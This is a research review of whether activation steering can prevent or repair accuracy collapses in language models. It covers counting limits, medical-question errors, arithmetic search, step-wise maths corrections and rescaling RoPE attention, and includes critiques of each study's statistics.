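Counting is the most direct test so far of whether changing a model's activations can prevent or repair a sudden loss of accuracy. Researchers can find the length at which a model starts to miscount, then edit its activations below and above that length. Some edits change the answer while the model still counts correctly, but none has reliably restored the right answer past the limit. No published experiment seems to have steered a model from the first item onward to prevent miscounting.

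### An attempted repair in Gemma 3 27B

The main evidence comes from a paper by Dai and Fan that has had three versions, with different titles and partly different experiments. The first version, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, includes the repair described here. The second, *Language models fail at extended rule following* (Dai and Fan, 2026), gives the repair's results in more detail. The current version, *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, omits the repair and reports similar edits in six other open models.

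In both earlier versions, Gemma 3 27B counted repeated items correctly up to 26 and made its first error at 27. It soon kept giving the same few answers, first 60 and later 100. Dai and Fan recorded the activation at the final prompt token at layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 of 62. At each layer they found a direction along which the activation's position, the count coordinate, changed linearly with the true count. This linear relationship held up to the limit and broke down at the same length as the model's answers became wrong.

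They then tried to repair failed runs by putting the coordinate back where it should have been:

1. They took activations from successful counts and found their centre m and the count direction v. The coordinate is z = v·(h − m).
2. They fitted a straight line, z = a + b × count, to the successful counts.
3. For a sequence that the model miscounted, they extended the line to the true count to get a target for z.
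4. At the final prompt token, they shifted the activation along v until z reached the target, and left everything else unchanged.
5. They let the model answer.

Suppose z is 5 at a count of 20 and rises by 0.5 per item. The line predicts 15 at a count of 40. If z is only 9 in a failed run of 40 items, the repair adds 6v.

According to the first version, such repairs did not reliably recover failed counts. The second version reports 40 trials on sequences of 27 to 160 items, in which the repair never produced the right answer. It also lowered the correct answer's score relative to competing answers by 0.256 on average. Shifting the coordinate at an early layer often left it much further from its target by layer 53.

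The size of the shift used in the repair depended on the true count, so the researchers were in effect giving the model the answer. Ordinary steering against drift would lack this advantage. Dai and Fan conclude that the count depends on many features together, and that moving one coordinate pushes the activation into a state the model never normally reaches.

That may be right, but the experiment tested recovery, not continuous steering. By the final prompt token, the model had already read every item and stored the keys and values for each one. If the activations started to go wrong at item 20, steering while the model read the list might have prevented it.

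The edit may also have been in the wrong place. In the second version, Dai and Fan replaced the final token's whole activation with one from a run with a different count. This had no effect at layers 16, 31 and 40 and changed the answer only at layer 53. Shifting the activation along one direction was unlikely to work at layers where replacing all of it did nothing. Yet adding the count direction at layer 31 did change answers below the limit. The added vector may have been much larger than the natural difference between two counts, but Dai and Fan don't explain the discrepancy.

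### Editing the count while the model reads

The paper's current version makes the failed repair look even less informative. Dai and Fan set the count coordinate at the final prompt token to new values in six models, on sequences the models could count. The answer stayed the same at almost every layer tested. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, where extreme values sometimes produced one fixed wrong answer. If this edit can't change the count when a model is counting correctly, its failure to fix a miscount doesn't show that the count is gone.

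They also separated the difference between two runs' activations into the part along the count coordinate and the rest. At the last layer, transferring the whole difference produced the other run's answer in all 20 trials for each model, while transferring only the part along the coordinate never did. That part made up only 3 to 9% of the difference's squared length, so the result doesn't show which of the remaining directions matter.

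The experiment closest to online steering changed the activations of the items themselves. To raise the running count by 5, for example, Dai and Fan gave item 30 the part of the activation that item 35 normally has, item 31 the part that item 36 has, and so on. They changed 8 to 32 directions at once, depending on the model. The edits began a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the sequence and continued to its end.

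The table shows how far the answer moved for each item added to or subtracted from the running count, using the most responsive layer in each model. A value of 1 would mean the answer changed by exactly the amount added or subtracted.

| | Below the limit | Random direction, below the limit | Past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.52 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.43 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
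| gpt-oss-120b | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

Below the limit, three models responded to edits of their running count. In Gemma 4 26B, raising the count by 8 raised the answer by about 4. Past the limit, no model's answer followed the edit to any useful extent, though random edits of the same size now had a strong effect on Gemma 4 26B's answers.

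These results are evidence against a simple repair, since the edits covered many items and began well before the end. But Dai and Fan shifted the count by a fixed amount to see whether the answer would change with it. They did not learn a direction for "losing count" and keep the model from moving along it, so whether drift causes the collapse remains untested.

In another test, they compressed the running count in an overlong sequence so that the last item looked like the highest count the model could handle. With a limit of 60 and a sequence of 75 items, for example, the last item would look like item 60. Gemma 4 26B then gave the compressed count as its answer, while the other five models did not recover. That answer was wrong, but it suggests this model could still report a count when the items' activations stayed within the familiar range.

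A larger edit made some models continue from a different count. Dai and Fan replaced the activations of the last eight to twelve items with those from a sequence of another length, then added more items. If the replacement came from a sequence of 40 and ten items followed, the model should answer 50. The smaller gpt-oss model gave exactly the predicted total in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20, and the larger gpt-oss model in 7 of 18. Replacing a run's activations with its own had no effect.

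In gpt-oss-20b, replacing four or fewer items had no effect, and neither did starting the replacement at layer 9 or later. The edit to a single token in Gemma 3 27B may therefore have been far too small, although the models differ. The successful edits also supplied a complete count from another run, which a drift direction can't supply.

### Is the count lost or unread?

Accuracy could collapse because the model loses the exact count, or because the count is present but doesn't reach the output. The two cases need different kinds of steering.

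A model could lose count in at least two ways. Drift might gradually blur the activations, in which case steering from the start could preserve them. Or, as Dai and Fan suggest, the model might have learned only a limited set of distinct states for counts and run out of them. In that case, holding a projection steady would not create new states.

If the count is present but unread, steering need not act early. A late edit could work by weakening whatever makes the model answer "100" instead of reading the count. The predictions would be roughly these:

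| | Drift blurs the count | The model runs out of states | The count is unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on sequences past the limit | Fails | Fails | Finds the count |
| Steering from the first item | Raises the limit | Little effect | Helps if it also corrects the output |
| Steering only at the end | Little effect | Little effect | Can restore the answer |

Gemma 3 27B's count coordinate broke down along with its answers. This could mean that the model lost the count, but Dai and Fan fitted the coordinate only to successful counts. Past the limit, the model might represent the count in a different way that the coordinate doesn't capture.

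Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, trained probes to read list lengths from Qwen 2.5 32B's activations. A probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 items predicted about 9.9 for every list of 11 to 15 items, and was never right. A probe trained on lists of 3 to 15 items identified the longer lengths correctly in 75 to 93% of cases. The activations therefore encoded the longer lengths, but the first probe could not extrapolate to them. Extending a line beyond the counts used to fit it, as the repair in Gemma 3 27B did, may give the wrong target for the same reason.

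The evidence from the six models has the same problem, because Dai and Fan trained these probes only on lengths below the limit. Just past the limit, the predicted count at the earliest layer tested still rose with the true count in five models, by 0.32 to 0.51 per item. At the last layer, it fell as the true count rose in all six. The predicted count was exactly right in no more than 11% of cases at any layer. Dai and Fan describe what remains as a weakened signal of magnitude, but it may be stronger than these results suggest.

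Sequences that mix the target item with other items give better evidence that a model holds a count it doesn't use, because the count and the total length can vary separately. On these sequences, the six models answered correctly only 10 to 48% of the time, at counts well within their limits for identical items. A probe came within one item of the correct count in 43 to 86% of cases. It did so more often than the model itself for four of the six models, but found the exact count more often for only three. So the models often hold an approximate count that they fail to use, but they don't reliably hold an exact count that steering could recover.

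Two other studies give stronger evidence that a model can hold the correct count without using it in its answer. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five models to count repeated words. In Llama 3.2, a probe could read the correct count at the same layer where the wrong answer formed. Changing the separator from spaces to commas was enough to correct some models. Those models can probably count to ten, but such short lists provide little evidence about limits in the hundreds.

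Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, argues that models represent the count internally, but along directions poorly aligned with the digits they have to output. Retraining only the part of the output step that scores digits raised accuracy to between 60.7 and 100% across four tasks when the model had to choose among digits, but accuracy stayed at 0% when it could write freely. Garcia then trained a small addition to the attention weights using LoRA, and accuracy in free writing reached 83.1%.

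This remedy is useful, but it complicates his explanation. Attention moves information between tokens, so if changing attention corrects the answer, the fault can't lie only in the final conversion to digits. The count may be present at one token or layer but fail to reach another. It would still be "unread", but a steering vector at the output wouldn't fix the problem.

The answer may differ by task. Short lists of words provide good evidence that the model has the count but doesn't use it. For long runs of identical items, the evidence suggests that the model keeps an approximate count but may lose the exact one.

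### A zero-sum trade on short lists

Ait Hou and colleagues also tested whether steering could recover counts that a probe could read. They gave seven models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked only for the number of items. Several models did much worse on odd lengths. On lists of common words, Qwen 2.5 32B was right every time at 10 items, 5% of the time at 11 and 75% at 12. Accuracy recovers as the list gets longer, so the drop at 11 is not a threshold like those in Dai and Fan's work.

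The number of tokens doesn't explain the errors either. All seven models did better on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, even though at 15 items the random strings took about four times as many tokens per item.

When a model answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the true count in 85 to 96% of cases, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. But setting the probe's reading to the correct count did not correct the answers. As with Dai and Fan's count coordinate, an observer could read the count along the probe's direction, but the model didn't seem to use it to answer.

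Ait Hou and colleagues had more success with a different vector. They averaged the activations for each list length and added the difference between the true length and the model's wrong answer:

h′ = h + β × (mean for true length − mean for wrong answer)

If Qwen answered "12" for a list of 11, the steering vector was the mean for 11 minus the mean for 12, multiplied by a β of 2, 4 or 8. It was added at the latest token on every step of generation. At the best settings, this fixed about 33% of the odd-length failures in Qwen 32B, 43% in Qwen 14B and 28% in Gemma 2 27B.

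The method requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it isn't a practical repair. It also caused new errors. The researchers tested it on lists that the models had counted correctly, steering each model away from a number it tended to favour. Gemma's accuracy on these lists fell from 100% to 35%. At those rates, steering 100 failures and 100 correct answers would improve 28 answers and worsen 65.

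They call this a zero-sum trade, meaning that gains on some lists come with losses on others. It makes sense if the vector mainly changes which number the model prefers. A push from "12" towards "11" helps when the list has 11 items and hurts when it has 12. Choosing the right direction would require the list's length, and software that already had the length could just print it.

Changing the strength of a late MLP's output in Qwen 32B raised accuracy on even-length lists, where it was already higher, from 75.5% to 86.5%, but lowered it on odd-length lists from 65.3% to 58.1%. With 600 even-length lists and 700 odd-length ones, that meant about 66 more right answers on even lengths and 50 fewer on odd lengths, so overall accuracy rose only from about 70% to 71%. Reversing the MLP's output at half strength corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 right ones wrong.

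A small test overstated the effect of the reversal. In eight Gemma failures, the reversal seemed to fix about 69%. When Ait Hou and colleagues used all 112 failures, choosing the layer on one half of the data and testing on the other, the figure fell to 5.5%. The corrected figures for Qwen 32B and 14B were 20% and 25%.

Forcing the models to enumerate the items before giving the total worked far better than any of these edits. Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B reached 98 to 100% accuracy on both odd and even lengths from 10 to 15. OLMo 2 32B, which had previously got almost none right, reached 97% on odd lengths and 100% on even ones. Each model was tested on only 120 lists, but the differences are too large for the small sample to matter much.

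Enumeration probably works because the model can recognise each word in a list and match a written number to it, which it can't do in a long run of the letter "a". Dai and Fan found that reasoning raised the limit by 64% and 113% in the two gpt-oss models but lowered it by 40% in Gemma 4 26B, which kept recounting until it ran out of tokens. Any claim that steering helps counting should therefore include a comparison with writing the steps out, on the same model and the same kind of list.

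### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test would take one open model with a known counting limit and vary when the steering acts. Six conditions would cover the main possibilities:

- no steering;
- steering at every item from the first;
- steering only at items past the normal limit;
- one directional ablation at the final prompt token, across all layers;
- a random vector of equal length at every item from the first;
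- a remedy without steering, such as reasoning or enumeration.

Gemma 4 26B or gpt-oss-20b would be a sensible choice, because editing the items' activations can change these models' counts below the length where accuracy collapses. A failure would be hard to interpret in a model such as Qwen3.6 35B, where the same edits did almost nothing.

Researchers should learn the direction from right and wrong answers at the same length, so that it doesn't encode length itself. They would need to use lengths where the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and varying the repeated word would produce both outcomes. They could then learn the direction from some words and test it on others.

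The main measure would be the length at which accuracy falls to 50%. If accuracy crosses 50% more than once, the last crossing should count, because steering that starts only after the normal limit can't improve accuracy on shorter sequences. The full curve of accuracy against length also matters, since a steering vector could raise accuracy on long sequences while lowering it on short ones.

Here is how the results might look. All the numbers in this example are invented, including the normal limit of 100 items. The middle columns show the percentage of right answers at each length.

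| Condition | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | Length at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 95 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Steering from item 1 | 95 | 90 | 74 | 34 | 5 | 132 |
| Steering from item 101 | 95 | 50 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One removal at the end | 95 | 52 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 101 |
| Random vector from item 1 | 90 | 45 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Reasoning without steering | 97 | 96 | 93 | 80 | 50 | 160 |

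With steering from item 1, accuracy falls from 74% at 120 items to 34% at 140, or 2 points per item, so it reaches 50% at 132. These results would be good evidence that drift damages the count while the model reads, because early steering helps but late steering and a random vector do not. They would also show that steering only delays the collapse, which still happens by 160 items. Reasoning would still be the better remedy in practice.

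If late steering and removing the direction at the end also reached about 132, the model probably still represented the count but did not read it. If none of the steering conditions helped, the model might have run out of states, or the researchers might have chosen the wrong direction. Adding the direction to short sequences would help distinguish these explanations, because it should make the model lose count early if the direction causes the collapse.

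The test would also need repeated scans. Dai and Fan scanned Gemini 3.7 Flash five times and measured limits from 290 to 394, with a standard deviation of about 12% of the average. With the same relative spread, the hypothetical gain of 32 items would be less than two standard errors with one scan per condition and about four with five scans.

Dai and Fan's results show that a single scan can be unreliable. In one scan, giving Gemini a second task seemed to cut its counting limit by 36%, but averaged over five scans, the limit was 8% higher with the second task than without it.

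## Tests on reasoning, question answering and long-context retrieval

Models tend to do worse on longer problems, but most tasks, unlike counting, have no clear length at which accuracy collapses, so steering is judged by whether it produces more right answers. In two studies it didn't, even though the researchers could partly detect errors from the activations. In a third, corrections between the steps of a solution seemed to help with longer maths problems. A fourth study improved results on many long-context tasks, but it did so by changing how attention handles distance, not by steering the residual stream.

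### Medical exam questions

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied mistakes on questions that a model can usually answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each of 10,178 multiple-choice medical questions ten times, reasoning step by step. Liu classed wrong answers as "overthinking" if they were longer than 200 tokens and at least six of the ten answers to the same question were right. These made up 31% of all wrong answers.

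In practice, "overthinking" means a wrong answer to a question that the model usually gets right. The definition also requires the answer to be longer than 200 tokens, but this excluded almost nothing, since more than 99% of wrong answers were that long. Despite the name, the definition doesn't establish that the model failed because it wrote too much. Steering should work well on these errors, since the model evidently has most of the knowledge it needs.

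A linear probe on the last token's activation distinguished overthinking from other kinds of error with 71.6% accuracy, but always guessing "other" would score 66.7%, and the probe detected only 34% of overthinking cases. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two groups, was 62.3%. The abstract wrongly gives 71.6% as the balanced figure. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, balanced accuracy was only 54.4%, which means much of the signal appears while the model writes. A separate probe distinguished overthinking from right answers with 81.5% accuracy.

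Liu then made steering vectors by subtracting the mean activation for each type of error from the mean for correct answers. Adding one should push the model towards correct answers. One version used the vector for the type of error it detected, and another used a single direction shared by all the types. Liu applied the vectors throughout each answer, which could run to 600 tokens. At the main strength, their norm was about 17% of the activations' norm. The table shows results on 1,273 new questions, of which the unsteered model answered about 65% correctly.

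| Intervention | Change in accuracy, in points | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction, strength 1.5 | −12.1 | 28.2% | 33.7% |
| Direction for the detected error, strength 1.5 | −0.2 | 32.0% | 17.4% |
| The same at five neighbouring layers | −1.6 | 35.5% | 22.2% |
| Direction from the 81.5% probe, strength 1.5 | +1.5 | 36.0% | 15.8% |
| The same probe direction, strength 3 | −3.8 | 33.7% | 22.4% |
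| Directional ablation of overthinking | −3.6 | 31.3% | 20.7% |

None of the 29 settings for adding a vector reliably improved accuracy. The observed gain of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. Nine settings on Qwen2.5-7B changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. A software fault is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement, because the same code raised refusals on 50 borderline requests from 4 to 9.

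The average change can be near zero even when many individual answers change. In the second row, steering corrected about 142 wrong answers and made about 144 right ones wrong. Gains and losses also roughly cancelled out on short lists. Some of these answers would have changed without steering, because the model chose its tokens with a little randomness.

Liu attributes the failure to an overlap between the errors and the model's reasoning. About 88% of each error vector's squared length lies along the shared direction, which may also carry information the model needs for reasoning. If so, pushing along that direction would disturb the reasoning as well as the error. Liu accepts that another explanation fits equally well, which is that the overthinking direction is itself necessary for correct reasoning.

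The overlap also makes the 12.1-point loss harder to interpret. If 88% of the targeted vectors' squared length lies along the shared direction, they point almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of about 0.94. Yet one method lost 12.1 points and the other lost 0.2. The targeted method chooses its vector by comparing the activation with each error type, so the two methods may have differed in more than direction.

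Liu used random directions as a control only for ablation. Removing each of ten random directions changed accuracy on 300 questions by +0.3 points on average and −2.0 at worst, while removing the overthinking direction lowered it by 3.9 points. The harm from ablation therefore depends on the direction, but it is unclear whether adding a random vector of the same length would also have lowered accuracy by 12 points.

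#### Steering at different times

Liu also varied when the steering acted. Steering only the first half of the answer lowered accuracy by 11.0 points, while steering only the second half and steering the whole answer each lowered it by 7.0. Starting earlier therefore did not help, but the extra harm from steering only the first half may be noise, since steering the whole answer includes the first half.

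Steering only when a probe predicted a wrong answer also did not clearly improve results. On 300 questions, a constant vector lowered the score by 8.0 points. The best conditional version raised it by 2.7 points, too little to rule out chance. One problem was that Liu had trained the probe on the last tokens of finished answers. Partway through an answer, it flagged 93% of tokens as leading to a wrong answer, so it was hardly selective. A trigger for correcting drift would need to be trained on the kind of token where it will be used.

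The only significant gain came from a small neural network that calculated a different correction for each activation. It raised accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7%, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. Accuracy without steering varied by more than this across separate runs, from 64.0% to 67.4%, so the result needs repeating.

Two other remedies worked better. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, to 72.7%, but took ten times the computation. Liu also used a probe for right and wrong answers to decide which ones to withhold. Of the 60% of answers that the probe rated highest, 72.3% were right, 5.5 points more than without the filter. The activations were therefore useful for spotting errors, even though steering did not correct them.

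These experiments tested continuous steering over a whole answer and show that it can fail on ordinary reasoning errors. They did not measure steered accuracy at different lengths, so we can't tell from them whether steering would slow a decline that comes with length.

### Arithmetic searches with dead ends

It can be hard to tell exactly where medical reasoning went wrong. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* instead uses a number puzzle in which software can check each step. The player combines up to six numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 10 and the target is 35, multiplying 3 by 10 leaves 5 and 30, which add up to 35. Adding 3 and 10 leaves 5 and 13, which can't be combined to make 35, so the player has to go back.

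The researchers trained a model with 3 million parameters to write out its search, including any backtracking, and it solved 71% of puzzles. They then looked for two kinds of direction, one for whether the target was still within reach and one for whether the final answer would be right.

The labels for the first kind may contain errors. The paper calls the numbers 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 a dead end for the target 425, but 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425. This may only be a slip in the example. Labels for the final answer are easier to get right, since the software only has to evaluate one expression.

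Early in the search, linear probes predicted the final result better than chance. By the end, they ranked a right solution above a wrong one about 94% of the time. The late result is unsurprising because the text itself often shows by then whether the model has reached the target.

Steering with these directions changed few answers. The researchers chose their settings on one set of puzzles and tested them on 256 others. When they steered attention heads, difference-of-means vectors corrected at most 5 answers, and the same setting spoilt 4. Vectors optimised for the right answer corrected 5 and spoilt 3. Probe vectors applied to all 22 heads corrected 3 and spoilt 7. Steering other parts of the model gave no consistent gain either. With 256 puzzles, the test could have missed an improvement of one or two percentage points, but it should have shown a large one.

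The failure of the optimised vectors is the most informative. The researchers optimised them to make a correct final answer more probable after text the unsteered model had already written, but in the test the steered model wrote its own text. A vector can make the correct answer more probable at the end of a given search without improving the search. A test that replays fixed text could therefore overstate how much steering would help in practice.

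*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* steers only at chosen points in the search, not at every token, and does not report the effect by solution length. As a control, it steers randomly chosen attention heads, which did about as well as the selected ones. It has no control with random vectors, but steering produced no consistent gain, so this matters less than it would if steering had worked. The larger uncertainty is whether a 3-million-parameter model trained on one puzzle behaves like a general language model.

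### Corrections between the steps of a solution

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that steering can improve reasoning. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to solve grade-school maths problems in numbered steps and recorded the activation just before each "Step" marker. Right and wrong solutions followed similar paths at first. The activation moved a distance of about 170 between steps 1 and 2 in both, but between the last step and the final answer it moved 115 in right solutions and 102 in wrong ones. A classifier using activations from these late stages ranked a right solution above a wrong one up to 87% of the time.

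Their steering method pulls a solution back when it strays from the usual path:

1. Reduce the activations from right solutions to 128 numbers each, using principal component analysis.
2. Average them separately for each step, which gives a typical position for step 1, step 2 and so on.
3. In a new solution, measure how far each step lies from its typical position, and keep a running total of these distances.
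4. If either the distance or the total passes a limit, move the activation towards the typical position along the 32 main directions. Otherwise leave it alone.

The running total can catch slow drift. Suppose the limits at step 4 are 5 for a single distance and 12 for the total. A solution that has been 4 away at every step stays within the first limit, but its total of 16 exceeds the second. The method also compares each step only with the same step in other solutions, so a difference in step number can't be mistaken for an error.

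With steering, accuracy rose from 75.44% to 83.04% on problems that took six steps and from 67.69% to 75.38% on those that took seven. It hardly changed on problems of five steps or fewer. At least 97% of the answers that were right without steering stayed right.

These gains are substantial but probably come from few problems. The percentages fit groups of 171 six-step and 65 seven-step problems, which would mean 13 and 5 more right answers. Even if steering corrected five seven-step answers and spoilt none, the p-value would be about 0.06. The six-step result is much harder to attribute to chance. If nothing else changed, the 18 extra right answers would raise overall accuracy on the 1,319 test problems by about 1.4 points.

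Sun and colleagues measure accuracy by number of steps, which makes this the closest of these experiments to a test of length. But problems with more steps are also harder, so the pattern might reflect difficulty rather than length. Seven steps is still short, and accuracy fell only modestly between six and seven steps, from 75% to 68%. The steering was online but not continuous: it acted only between steps, and only when a solution broke a limit. They report no random-vector control, so we can't tell whether the typical path mattered or whether any disturbance at those points would have helped.

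The method defines the typical path at the final layer. An edit there comes too late to change any keys or values, so it can't reach later tokens through the KV cache. It can only change which token comes next, and at that point the next token would normally be "Step". The correction may therefore work partly by changing whether the model starts another step, gives its answer or writes something else. Comparing it with a simple edit to the probabilities of the tokens that begin each of these options would show whether the full method is necessary.

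The typical path may also need relearning for each kind of task. When Sun and colleagues applied their classifier for telling right solutions from wrong ones to harder maths problems, its score fell from 0.87 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. On the original problems without the fixed format, its score fell to 0.60.

#### Intervening only when an error seems likely

The same study compares intervening on every problem with intervening only on the 12% that the classifier flagged, in both cases just before the final answer. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

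| Intervention | On every problem | On flagged problems only |
|---|---|---|
| Insert another "Step" | −1.59 | +0.91 |
| Insert a sentence about double-checking step by step | −11.70 | +0.23 |
| Insert "Wait" and a promise to double-check | −30.50 | −0.68 |
| Steer the last five layers away from ending | +0.45 | +0.76 |

Selecting problems mostly prevented harm, and even in the best case the gain was less than one point. Inserting another "Step" corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions that the classifier had flagged, but it also made 14 correct solutions wrong. As in the medical study, errors were easier to detect than to correct.

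### Ending the reasoning sooner

Steering could also improve accuracy indirectly, by stopping needless reasoning before errors build up. With a constant 1% error rate per step, cutting a solution from 100 steps to 50 would raise its chance of success from 37% to 61%. This works only if the model doesn't need the removed steps, for example to catch earlier mistakes.

Sun and colleagues found a direction for ending the reasoning by subtracting the activations before each step from the activation before the final answer, then averaging the differences. Adding this direction shortened the reasoning, and subtracting it made the reasoning longer. Accuracy changed by only about one point up to a strength of 0.4. Length changed fairly smoothly up to about 0.8, but beyond that the model began to repeat itself. Modest steering could therefore save tokens without much harm, but it did not clearly reduce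 errors. VERS, which reduces self-doubt in a model's reasoning, also shortened answers, with little loss of accuracy on easy problems and a larger loss on hard ones.

The evidence that extra reasoning causes errors is mixed. Making the model write "Wait" before every answer lowered accuracy by 30.5 points, but steering it to continue reasoning raised accuracy slightly. The steering vector also raised accuracy on harder maths problems from 36.4% to 38.2%, or nine more right answers out of 500. The drop therefore probably came more from the inserted words, which may have led the model to abandon right answers, than from the extra length.

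The medical study does not support shortening answers either. Longer answers to the "overthinking" questions were somewhat less accurate, but the correlation was weak (−0.164), and harder questions may need longer answers. When Liu prompted for a concise answer, accuracy fell by 1.0 point, and when Liu left out the instruction to reason step by step, it rose by 0.6 points. Neither change was distinguishable from chance.

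On a task with a degradation threshold, this route would keep the output below the threshold but wouldn't raise the threshold itself. That could help when the model decides how much to write, but it can't help when the task sets the length, as in counting 200 items or finding a fact in a long document.

### Attention over long distances

The largest gains on long inputs come from changing how selected attention heads represent distance, without adding a steering vector or editing the residual stream (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026, *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*). Many current models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The pairs rotate at different speeds. In a typical setup with 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair makes more than 5,000 full turns and the slowest about a hundredth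 of one.

For one query and one key at distance m, the attention score before softmax is a sum of waves:

score = a₁ × cos(ω₁m + φ₁) + a₂ × cos(ω₂m + φ₂) + …

Each ω is the speed of one pair, and the sizes a and offsets φ depend on the query and key. The fast waves help the model distinguish neighbouring positions, but they can also make it favour the wrong token.

Suppose a head should score key A higher than key B, and the gap between their scores at distance m is 2 + 3 × cos(m), with angles in radians. At distance 0 the gap is 5, so A scores higher. At distance 3 it is about −1, so B scores higher, although neither key's content has changed. Wu and colleagues call this semantic reversal. Halving the fast wave, 3 × cos(m), makes the gap at distance 3 about +0.5, so A scores higher again. But it also halves the change in the gap from one position to the next. If that change becomes too small,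 the head can no longer distinguish neighbouring positions, a problem they call positional insensitivity.

The researchers used queries and keys saved during ordinary runs to estimate whether semantic reversal or positional insensitivity was relatively worse in each of 49 task settings. Semantic reversal was mostly worse in reasoning tasks, while positional insensitivity was mostly worse in tasks that required retrieving several items. They weakened the fast waves or stopped their rotation for the reasoning tasks, and strengthened the fast waves for the retrieval tasks. They changed only the heads that seemed important for the task and kept the model's weights fixed.

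Accuracy improved in 63.3% of settings for Qwen3-8B and 65.3% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The largest gains were 20 and 25 points. But Wu and colleagues tried several interventions in each setting and reported the best result, measured on the same examples they used to choose it. They describe this as an exploratory search.

Picking the best candidate can produce apparent gains by luck. If two interventions each had an independent 50% chance of raising the score, at least one would raise it 75% of the time. The share of settings that improved is therefore weak evidence by itself. A gain of 20 or 25 points is harder to explain by luck, unless the setting had few examples. Choosing the intervention on half the examples and testing it on the other half would give a much more reliable estimate.

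The usual random-vector control doesn't apply, because the method adds no vector. The closest equivalents would be rescaling the same number of randomly chosen heads, or strengthening the fast waves where the diagnosis calls for weakening them. The change is part of how the selected heads calculate attention, so it presumably acts at every token, as continuous steering does. Like SKOP, it is meant to keep attention on the right tokens, but it has no direction representing "has drifted" and no projection to hold steady.

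Wu and colleagues also derive a distance range beyond which, under certain conditions, one comparison between two keys can't avoid both problems, however strong the fast waves are. This limit could contribute to a degradation threshold, but it applies to a single comparison in a single head. A model combines many heads over many layers, so the limit doesn't predict the length at which the model's answers become wrong. The main results list gains for each task setting but include no curve of accuracy against length.

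Testing the connection would require plotting the same kind of curve as in the counting experiment proposed earlier, with and without the rescaled heads. None of the three studies, on medicine, puzzles and reasoning steps, finds such a collapse and then uses continuous steering to get the model past it.
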